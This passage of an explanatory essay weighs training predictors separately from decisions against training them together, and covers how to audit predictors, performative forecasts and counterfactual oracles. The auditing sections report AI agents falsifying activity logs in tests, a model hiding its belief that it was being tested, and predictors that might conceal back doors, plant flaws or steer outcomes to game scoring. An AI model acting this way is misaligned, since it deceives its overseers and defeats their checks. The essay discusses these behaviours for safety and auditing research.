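The SPO loss also ignores scale. If the predictor multiplied the times for both roads by ten, the driver would make the same choice and the loss would be the same. Training on this loss alone therefore does not teach the predictor to give times in real minutes. It can improve the driver's choice of road while making the predictions less useful for other decisions, and another agent that needs to know when to leave for the airport might not be able to use them.

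### How large the gains are

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in a survey also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ordinary training for accuracy with ten decision-focused methods on seven problems. The first problem was to find the shortest path across a small grid using predicted lengths for its edges. When a linear predictor could represent the true lengths exactly, ordinary training gave the best decisions. As the researchers made the true relationship more curved, ordinary training fell behind, and at the most curved setting all but one of the decision-focused methods beat it.

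The gains from decision-focused training varied widely between problems, and no method was best on all of them. On terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II, every decision-focused method that could be run beat ordinary training by a large margin, and the margin grew with the size of the map. On a problem of choosing investments, ordinary training did very well and four of the decision-focused methods did worse. On a scheduling problem, several of the methods took almost 100 times as long to train because they had to solve the scheduling problem repeatedly during training. Methods that reused stored solutions were much faster.

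These comparisons don't show how much performance a strong general predictor would lose if it were kept separate from the decision. Mandi and colleagues used simple linear predictors for most of the problems to test how well the methods cope with inaccurate predictions. Larger models trained on more data may lose less from the separation.

*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes a trial in India that tested the approach on real people. The non-profit ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Health workers can phone only some of them to encourage them to continue. The trial randomly assigned 9,000 participants to three equal groups. In two groups, health workers called 300 people a week for six weeks, chosen using a neural network that predicted how a call would affect each person's listening. The researchers trained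 one group's network to predict accurately and the other's to improve the estimated results of the calls chosen using its predictions. The third group received no calls.

Without calls, the participants' weekly declines in listening added up to 1,765. The separately trained network prevented 181, or 10 percent, while the decision-focused one prevented 560, or 31 percent. This difference is large given that only the training objective changed, but the paper doesn't give a significance test for it. In an earlier trial with 23,003 participants, a separately trained network prevented 32 percent of the decline. The results of separate training therefore differed between the two trials about as much as the two methods differed in the later trial.

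### When separate training does better

With limited data, separate training can beat integrated training even when only performance on a single task matters. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) compared the two in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, using decision problems with linear objectives. They assumed that the predictor was *well specified*, meaning that some setting of its weights describes the true relationship exactly.

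In the simplest example, the right choice between two actions depends on whether a measurement is above or below some threshold, and the system has to learn the threshold from noisy data. The simulations covered many sample sizes, from 32 to 2,048 observations, with 500 runs at each. Doubling the data halved the avoidable loss from decisions when prediction and decision were separate, but reduced it by only about 37 percent when they were integrated.

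The separate system learns more from each observation because it uses the size of every outcome to locate the threshold, while the integrated system uses only how well each possible threshold would have worked on the data. If no observation lies between two possible thresholds, both lead to the same decisions on the data, so the integrated system has no basis for choosing between them. Hu and colleagues add that a separate prediction is useful when a person makes the final decision, because that person can judge the prediction and choose how to use it.

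Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for decisions with nonlinear costs, such as the stocking problem, in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. With enough data, separate estimation does better than integrated estimation if the predictor is well specified, and worse if it is not.

Real predictors are never perfectly specified, so neither result settles whether separation or integration performs better in practice. A small team with little data and a reasonable model may do better by separating prediction from decision, while a team with plenty of data and a crude model may do better by integrating them. A large general predictor is probably close to well specified for common questions and less so for rare ones, so two agents built on the same predictor can lose different amounts of performance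 from separation.

Mandi and colleagues describe work by Tang and Khalil, who trained one predictor for several decision tasks at once. The predictor either gave the same forecasts for every task or had shared early layers and a separate output for each task. This worked well, particularly when data were scarce, but the method couldn't train the predictor for tasks that nobody had specified yet.

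### World models that ignore what one agent doesn't need

Developers of agents that act over many steps face a similar choice. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a world model that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, then uses it to plan. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert and colleagues (2020) pointed out that developers usually train the model to predict accurately but judge the agent by its reward, a difference they called *objective mismatch*. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to.

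*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains how separating prediction from decision can reduce performance when a model has limited capacity. A model trained to predict images may use most of its capacity on the background and leave out small moving objects, because the background contains far more pixels. In a video game with a screen of 10,000 pixels and a ball that covers four of them, a model that leaves out the ball can still get 99.96 percent of the pixels right, but it would be useless for playing the game.

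One remedy, which gives up the separation altogether, is to train the model and the agent on a single objective, as Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) did in *Mismatched No More*. Their training pushes the model towards realistic predictions and the agent away from situations where the model's predictions are unrealistic.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) describes what such a model can safely ignore. Planning algorithms repeatedly calculate the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next, a step called a Bellman update. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of behaviours and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every combination of the two. Errors that don't change these updates don't affect the plan, so a smaller model may be enough.

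Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal chances, and a robot values both at 10. A model that always predicts the red room still gives the right value for opening the door, because both rooms are worth 10. For a second robot that values the red room at 0 and the blue room at 20, the true value is still 10, but the model gives 0. Each new behaviour or value function that a model must work for can reduce, but never increase, the number of simplified models that will work. Value equivalence therefore describes precisely what an integrated design gains, which is a wider choice of simplified models, and what it gives up, which is the assurance that its model will give correct values for other behaviours and value functions.

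Grimm and colleagues cite MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, as an example of the principle's success. MuZero learned to play Go, chess and Atari games at a very high level by planning with a model that predicted rewards, the values of positions and promising moves, without having to predict the next image on the screen. A model that learns only what one task requires can therefore perform very well, but MuZero had to be trained separately for each game.

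*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) examines changes in the task or environment. It argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable for an agent with a single task, whose model can specialize in the situations that the agent's own behaviour produces. The mismatch matters much more when the environment changes, because the agent then depends on accurate predictions wherever its new behaviour takes it.

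*DT²* (2026) falls between a general model and one trained for a single agent. It trains digital twins, which are simulators of particular real systems, to rank candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) correctly. Such a simulator doesn't have to predict each policy's results accurately. Suppose three policies are worth 60, 70 and 80. A simulator that estimates 40, 50 and 60 is 20 too low for each but still ranks them correctly. One that estimates 68, 74 and 72 is off by at most 8, but it ranks the second-best policy first, and choosing that policy loses 10.

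A simulator trained to rank agents suits a developer who plans to build ten and keep the best, but only if the candidates are known when it is trained. A simulator that ranks today's agents correctly may be wrong about one proposed next year. A fair comparison between general and task-trained models therefore has to include tasks that neither was trained for.

### A procedure for measuring the gap

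A team can measure how much performance separation loses by building its own system both ways, with prediction and decision separate and with them combined, and comparing the two versions on several tasks. It shouldn't rely on results from other systems, because the performance gap in ordering stock has little bearing on the gap for a language model trained by reinforcement learning or a self-driving car trained end to end.

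Suppose a supermarket chain is considering a general predictor of customer demand. It starts with three tasks it already knows about: ordering stock, planning staff shifts and scheduling deliveries. After the predictor's developers have trained it and frozen its weights, a different team chooses three more tasks, such as deciding when to mark down fresh food. The developers must not know these tasks in advance, or they may unintentionally tailor the predictor to them.

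Both designs should learn from the same data, but an integrated agent that learns by acting produces new records. For example, a markdown agent that tries different discounts learns how customers respond to prices the shops have never charged. If only the integrated agent has those records, the test measures the value of the experiments as well as the value of integration. The predictor should therefore receive them too, as far as consequence-invariant training allows.

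Equal computing power can mean the same total computer time for each design or the same time per task. Suppose the chain has 600 hours of computer time. With an equal total, it might spend 540 hours on the predictor and 10 on each of six scaffolds, or 100 hours on each of six integrated systems. This comparison shows which design makes better use of limited computer time. With equal time per task, each integrated system would get the full 600 hours, or 3,600 in all. This comparison shows how much performance is lost through separation when total computer time is not a constraint. The chain should report both results, since a design could do better in one comparison and worse in the other.

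For each task, the chain should test the separate predictor with more than one interface. The results for the first shop might look like this, if we assume that the predictor reports a standard deviation of 15 and that the integrated system comes within $1 of the best possible result:

| System | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Separate predictor, mean only | $80 |
| Separate predictor, whole distribution | $37 |
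| Integrated system | $36 |
| Best order if the true distribution were known | $35 |

Of the $44 a day difference between the first and third systems, $43 comes from the interface, which engineers can fix without retraining anything. If the chain tested only those two systems, it would attribute the whole $44 to separation. For the three tasks chosen later, the chain should also try adapting one of its existing integrated systems, as in the worked valuation.

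The chain needs a common scale to compare tasks. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) uses *normalized regret*, which divides the extra cost of a system's decisions by the cost of perfect decisions made with full knowledge. If perfect decisions would cost $200 and the system's decisions cost $230, its normalized regret is 15 percent. This measure fails when perfect decisions cost nothing, as in the stocking problem, where a shop that knew the day's demand would order exactly the right amount. Mandi and colleagues had the same problem with investments, where the best choice was sometimes to buy nothing, so they reported the difference without dividing it. For a business, money is usually the simplest scale.

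Small gaps take a long time to measure. If one system orders 119 units and another 126, the second saves an average of $2 a day, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of about $21. Even if the chain tests both on the same 400 days, the average difference will have a standard error of about $1. Training results also vary by chance, so the chain should train each system several times. Mandi and colleagues ran ten trials of every method, each from a different random starting point.

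The chain should repeat the comparison with different amounts of data. If the integrated systems improve more slowly, as in the example by Hu and colleagues, they may look worse with one year of sales records and better with ten. The chain should also test both designs after a change in the environment, such as a competing shop opening nearby, and record how much retraining each needs to recover.

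Finally, the chain can compare the gap on each task with the break-even loss for that application, which was 25 in the worked valuation. The three tasks chosen after training deserve the most weight, because they test whether the chain can reuse the predictor.

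## Auditing a separate predictor

An auditor can check a rain forecaster using only its forecasts and a record of when it rained, without acting on them. A lawn-watering controller trained end to end is harder to audit. If the lawn turns brown, the cause could be a poor internal forecast or too much caution about watering, and the valve's record would look the same in both cases.

One audit of a forecaster can also serve every agent that uses it. The agents' developers still need to check its accuracy in the cases that matter to them, because a forecaster that is accurate on average over a year can still be inaccurate during thunderstorms.

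### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events that it gives a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it reports. Suppose it rains on 90 of 300 days. One forecaster reports 30 percent every day. Another reports 70 percent on 100 days, 70 of which are rainy, and 10 percent on the other 200, 20 of which are rainy. Both are calibrated, but the second is more useful. With the first forecaster, the wedding planner always rents a tent and the house painter always goes to work, and each loses an average of $300 a day. With the second, each loses about $233.

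An auditor therefore also needs a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability it really estimates. The Brier score, which is proper, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Using the plain difference looks just as reasonable, but it isn't proper. If the true chance of rain is 30 percent, the expected penalties are:

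| Reported chance | Squared difference (Brier) | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A team that scored its forecaster by the plain difference would push it to report no chance of rain. Under the Brier score, the forecaster that always reports 30 percent averages 0.21, and the more useful forecaster averages 0.13.

An auditor can score a prediction only if the outcome is known. If a guardrail blocks a software patch, nobody learns whether the patch would have interrupted payments, so the recorded outcomes come mostly from patches that the predictor rated as safe. The auditor can obtain some of the missing outcomes by installing a random sample of the blocked patches on spare servers.

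### Asking the same question in several forms

An auditor can find some of a predictor's errors before any outcomes are known. Suppose a predictor gives an 11 percent chance that payments will be interrupted in the week after a patch is installed, and an 80 percent chance that they won't be. The two should add up to 100 percent, so at least one is wrong by 4.5 percentage points or more. The chance of an interruption caused by the login library also can't exceed the chance of an interruption from any cause. An auditor can also add an irrelevant detail to the question, such as that the person asking wrote the patch, and see whether the answer changes.

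The Scientist AI's Predictor has no memory between queries, so an auditor could try thousands of versions of a question without the earlier ones affecting the later ones. Passing these consistency tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a predictor that puts the chance of an interruption at 2 percent and the chance of no interruption at 98 percent is consistent even if the true chance of an interruption is 11 percent.

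### Tracing a bad result to its cause

Suppose the painter's scheduler, which sends painters out whenever the chance of rain is below 50 percent, starts to produce a lot of complaints. With a separate forecaster, an auditor can check three possible causes:

| Finding | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rain fell on 30 of the 50 days with a 40 percent forecast | Wrong probability | Correct the forecaster |
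| Forecasts are calibrated, but spoiled paint now costs $2,000, so the cut-off should be 25 percent | Bad threshold | Change one number in the scaffold |
| Forecasts and cut-off are right for the paint, but the scheduler ignores how long customers wait | Bad goal | Add waiting time to the goal |

If a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of rain on each of 50 days and it rains on 30 of them, that is evidence of a fault. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would rain on 20 of those days on average, and 30 is almost three standard deviations higher. A single rainy day after a 40 percent forecast is no evidence of a fault.

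The auditor needs a log of each query, answer, cut-off and action, kept where the agent can't change it. Lu and Bengio describe cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7 percent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

A system with accurate forecasts, a sensible threshold and a good goal can still fail if its predictor forecasts something other than what the goal requires.

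### A health risk score that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programs that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used of these scores.

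The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The researchers linked the scores to data on what later happened to the patients, including diagnoses, laboratory results and medical costs.

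At the same score, Black patients were much sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

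The algorithm nevertheless predicted cost accurately. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination and distrust in medical care. The cost forecasts therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care.

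To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only what each had to predict. They then compared the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

| Predictor trained on | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
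| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group but had much less effect on how well the predictors found costly or sick patients. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

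Because the score was separate from the doctors' decisions, the researchers could compare it with cost and then with illness, and trace the fault to the choice of target. They could also simulate other ways of choosing patients without enrolling anyone. If they had audited enrolment alone, they would have had to separate the effect of the score from the effects of the doctors' judgment and the eligibility rules.

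But separation did not prevent the harm. Cost was a reasonable target for a program partly meant to save money, and the industry routinely judged such tools by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. Human review added little protection. The patients who joined the program were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent.

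The audit also depended on unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective. Less data may be enough for a first check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that could choose the least biased of the same three targets using the records of 1,024 patients, although somebody still has to think of a better target and collect data on it.

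Auditors can disagree even when they have the same scores. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, includes a 2018 paper by Joshua Loftus and colleagues that discusses COMPAS, a score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that the score's error rates differed by race. The score's maker replied that it was calibrated. Both claims can be true, and no score can be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups except in special cases, such as when it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Separating prediction from action makes such a score easier to test, but people still have to decide which standard it should meet.

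### The limit on testing for rare harms

Suppose a developer wants to confirm that the actions its predictor rates as safe cause harm less than once in 10,000 cases. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of no harm in *n* independent cases would be (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 30,000. The developer therefore needs about 30,000 cases without harm to be about 95 percent confident. If one harm occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases in total, with no second harm. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about three million cases without harm.

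Good average scores can't replace these tests. If a predictor reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the mistake adds less than a millionth to its expected Brier score. The predictor could make this mistake on every dangerous question and still have an excellent average score. A system that takes a million actions a day would cause 100 harms a day even at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

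The cases also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 cases provide much less evidence than 30,000 different cases. A separate predictor makes it easy to ask that many questions, but it doesn't make it easy to find that many known outcomes to check the answers against.

Developers can sometimes get around the limit by separately testing the steps that lead to a disaster. Suppose customers lose their records only if a patch corrupts the database and the backup then fails. About 300 patches without corruption would suggest that fewer than 1 in 100 patches corrupt the database, and 300 successful recoveries from deliberate corruption would suggest that the backup fails less than once in 100 attempts. Together, these 600 tests support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a patch leads to lost records, with somewhat less than 95 percent confidence.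 But the tests don't cover routes to disaster that nobody thought of.

### Explanation traces

An auditor can learn more from a forecast that comes with reasons. When the Scientist AI uses its Explainer, it can return the statements behind an answer, with the probability of each, as an *explanation trace*. In the patch example, the 11 percent risk depended on a 40 percent chance that the payment system used the login library. An engineer could check the code and find that the system doesn't use it, which would reduce the estimated risk to 1 percent. The auditor could also score many such statements separately to see whether the Predictor is worse at judging what software depends on or what happens when it fails.

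Ordinary language models also write out reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Bengio and colleagues want to tie the answer more closely to the reasoning. Their Predictor calculates its answer from the probabilities of the stated reasons, and training penalizes reasons whose probabilities don't fit the conclusion. The quick answers it gives without the Explainer come with no stated reasons to check.

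### Beliefs that the answers leave out

A trace contains only what the system puts into words. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the name *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, to the problem of finding out what else a system knows. Suppose a network has learned to recognize a kind of hidden back door that human inspectors always miss. When someone asks whether a patch contains a back door, the network could answer using what it has recognized, or it could predict what an inspector would say. If the training examples include only back doors that inspectors found, both ways of answering fit them equally well. An auditor who scored the answers against inspectors' reports would see no difference either.

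Bengio's reply relies on the rule that the Predictor must estimate whether a claim is true, even when its data show only that somebody made the claim. People use the same language to describe what they have observed and what they haven't, so Bengio expects the Predictor to learn to answer questions about hidden facts too.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee as a fallback. The Predictor sorts statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computing power, its confident answers are reliable, and the worst it can do is answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. For uncertain events, the user asks whether the probability lies within a certain range, a claim that is either true or false. If the Predictor can't confirm that the risk is low, the scaffold should not act.

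The guarantee applies only in the limit, and an auditor can't easily tell how close a real system is to that limit. Confirming that confident answers are wrong less than once in 10,000 cases would again take about 30,000 checked answers without an error. A Predictor that often answers "unknown" would also block much useful work.

Bengio accepts that this does not solve ELK. The network might hold information that it can't express in statements, and the meaning of its statements might drift from what people mean by them. He thinks this drift is unlikely but can't rule it out, and suggests testing for it by comparing the Predictor's use of language with an ordinary language model's.

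Bengio and colleagues argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because a predictor that hid a dangerous plan would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. In the 2025 talk, Bengio compared this to winning at Go by chance. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough at each of 100 turns, a random player wins with probability 10^−200.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors with similar training error. The second is how much training can multiply that share, since training does not pick predictors at random. If these were one in a trillion and one million, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small enough in practice, but do not measure either.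 The bound also leaves out harm from honest mistakes, such as the error in the health risk score.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network represents internally, which could give auditors evidence that doesn't depend on the network's answers. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025.

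Anthropic made the change partly because written reasoning may be getting less useful to auditors. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Translating a network's internal activity into text has been more successful than explaining the whole network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases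 in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. This is a working example of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The finding also makes the statistics on rare harms less reliable, since a model that recognizes tests might behave differently in them.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved way to read out the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute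 also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Researchers developed these tools on ordinary language models and can use them whether or not prediction is separate from action, so the tools alone are not a reason to prefer separation. But a separate predictor lets the auditor make a more specific comparison, between its internal activity and the probability it reports. If the activity indicates a back door in the patch but the predictor reports a 2 percent chance of one, the company can hold the patch and ask an engineer to check.

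## Checking that harm stays contained

A predictor with an excellent audit record can still help cause harm. Its forecasts may match the outcomes because they changed the outcomes, and if it accurately predicts the letter a swindler would write, a swindler can send that letter. Developers therefore also have to check what happens after people and agents receive its answers.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

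Suppose a newspaper uses an AI system to predict whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper reports that the bank is safe, depositors leave their money there and the bank survives, but if it predicts a run, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either forecast comes true once published, so comparing it with the outcome would reveal no fault.

A forecast that changes what it predicts is a *performative prediction*. Some prove false because people react to them, as when drivers avoid a road after hearing it will be jammed. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, describes the economist Oskar Morgenstern's conclusion that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes, as long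 as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the bank example a formula. If the newspaper announces a chance *p* of a run, the real chance becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). A forecast is a *fixed point* if the real chance equals the announced one, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The last column applies the Brier score to their formula:

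| Announced chance of a run | Real chance afterwards | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The Brier score treats the honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent as equally good, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other almost ruins it. A forecaster that chose its announcement to get the lowest penalty would announce that a run was certain. This is worse than either honest forecast because it is wrong by about 5 percentage points and makes a run more likely than any other announcement would. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this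 assumption explicitly in 1956.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a world with a single fixed point in which a different forecast scores better than the fixed point. With only two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but it has to make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percent.

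The solution is to change how the forecaster learns. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which set out the modern theory, distinguishes two aims. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error once its own influence is counted, and *performatively stable* if its use produces data on which no other model would do better. Training for optimality rewards steering outcomes, whereas training for stability treats the outcome as given, as a stop-gradient does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training for stability leads to fixed points under suitable conditions.

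The fixed point that retraining reaches can depend on where the forecasts happen to start. Suppose the newspaper announces a 50 percent chance of a run, finds that the real chance is 47.6 percent, and announces that figure next time. If it keeps updating this way, its forecasts fall to 10 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, they rise to 90 percent. The training doesn't favour a run, but a bad starting point can still produce one. If the world responds too strongly to the forecasts, retraining may never settle on a fixed point.

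Accuracy is therefore a weak test of a performative forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that developers can always find a calibrated predictor efficiently, however the world responds, if the predictor can randomize its forecasts. But he also shows that such a predictor may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a 50 percent forecast of a bank run leaves depositors so unsure that a run has an even chance, while a forecast of zero reassures everybody and prevents one. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first makes the world less predictable and gives nobody useful information.

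A developer can detect steering by withholding some forecasts at random. If bank runs follow 9 percent of published warnings but only 3 percent of equally strong warnings that the newspaper withheld, publication is probably causing runs.

Forecasts are often meant to change what people do, which creates a different problem when the model is retrained. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls it *performative bias*. Suppose 40 percent of a group of hospital patients would deteriorate without extra care, and 10 percent would with it. A model trained on old records predicts 40 percent, and the staff provide the care. A second model, trained on the new records, predicts 10 percent, and the staff may stop providing it. To avoid this, developers need to record what care each patient received and have the model predict what would happen without the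 extra care. A sudden fall in predicted risk after retraining, with no change in the patients, suggests that developers have not done this.

### Oracles that predict a world without their answers

Scoring a forecaster only on answers that nobody reads can remove its incentive to steer the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a forecaster a *counterfactual oracle*. Before anyone sees an answer, a random device decides whether to hide it. If the device hides the answer, an automatic system scores the oracle once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. The oracle can gain only when its answer influences nobody, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer.

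In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run would be 20 percent without any forecast. The oracle reports 20 percent, the newspaper prints it, and the chance falls to about 16 percent. The forecast is slightly too high, but the oracle had no incentive to push the bank in either direction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. Publishing the prediction changed the profit to 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 with the prediction hidden, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true once published.

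For some questions, the hidden-world answer is more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that prevent them. A counterfactual oracle can predict that a run is likely if nobody acts, and it isn't penalized if the warning prevents the run.

The method is practical only when an automatic system can check the answers and people can sometimes do without them. If the device hides one answer in 100, collecting 500 scores takes 50,000 questions. People also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate that and would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

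Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, perhaps only "yes" and "no". This suits a guardrail, but the protection weakens as answers accumulate, which matters for an agent that queries a predictor thousands of times a day. Just ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and some of those may be unsafe even if each answer is safe on its own.

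### How the Scientist AI chooses between consistent forecasts

The Scientist AI accounts for its own influence. Its scaffold queries the Predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper announced 10 percent, then 20 percent, and so on, and looks for announced figures that match the chance the Predictor gives. If none match exactly, the scaffold can choose the closest.

Three forecasts for the bank are consistent, so the scaffold needs a rule for choosing one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. Here that would be the 60 percent forecast, which makes a run more likely than not. Bengio and colleagues also let the scaffold prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, here the 10 percent forecast. That looks better for the bank, but the scaffold's preference then influences whether the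 bank survives. If the bank is insolvent, reassuring its depositors may hurt them. Bengio and colleagues require the rule to be explicit so that people can inspect it, but they leave the choice to the designers.

How to evaluate forecasts that were never published is still an open problem. If a newspaper publishes a forecast of 10 percent, no one can observe what would have happened if it had published 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues propose creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Whether a predictor could generalize from these situations to a real bank is an empirical question.

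### Predicting agents can recreate them

People write most text for a purpose, such as to persuade, sell or deceive. A system that predicts text well must therefore predict how people pursue goals. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the alignment researcher who writes as janus, describes language models as simulators and the characters they produce as *simulacra*. The same model can continue a doctor's letter or a swindler's without having the aims of either. But if a scaffold sends the swindler's letter, it can defraud the recipient whether or not the model shared the swindler's aims.

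In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens when users ask a predictor for work beyond human ability. A good predictor takes into account who probably wrote such work. Suppose advanced AI systems write 1 percent of security designs, and one in 10 of their designs is brilliant, compared with one in 10,000 human designs. A brilliant design then has a 91 percent chance of coming from an AI. If some of those AIs would plant a hidden flaw, an accurate imitation of their work might contain one too. Hubinger and colleagues therefore favour asking for work that capable people could have produced.

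The Scientist AI's "X said Y" records are meant to prevent this kind of imitation, but the Predictor is still capable of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that, in principle, the Predictor keeps everything needed to predict text one word at a time. A scaffold could query it for the probability of each possible next word in a swindler's letter, choose one, and repeat. Separating prediction from action prevents this imitation only if the interface or the scaffold rules out such queries.

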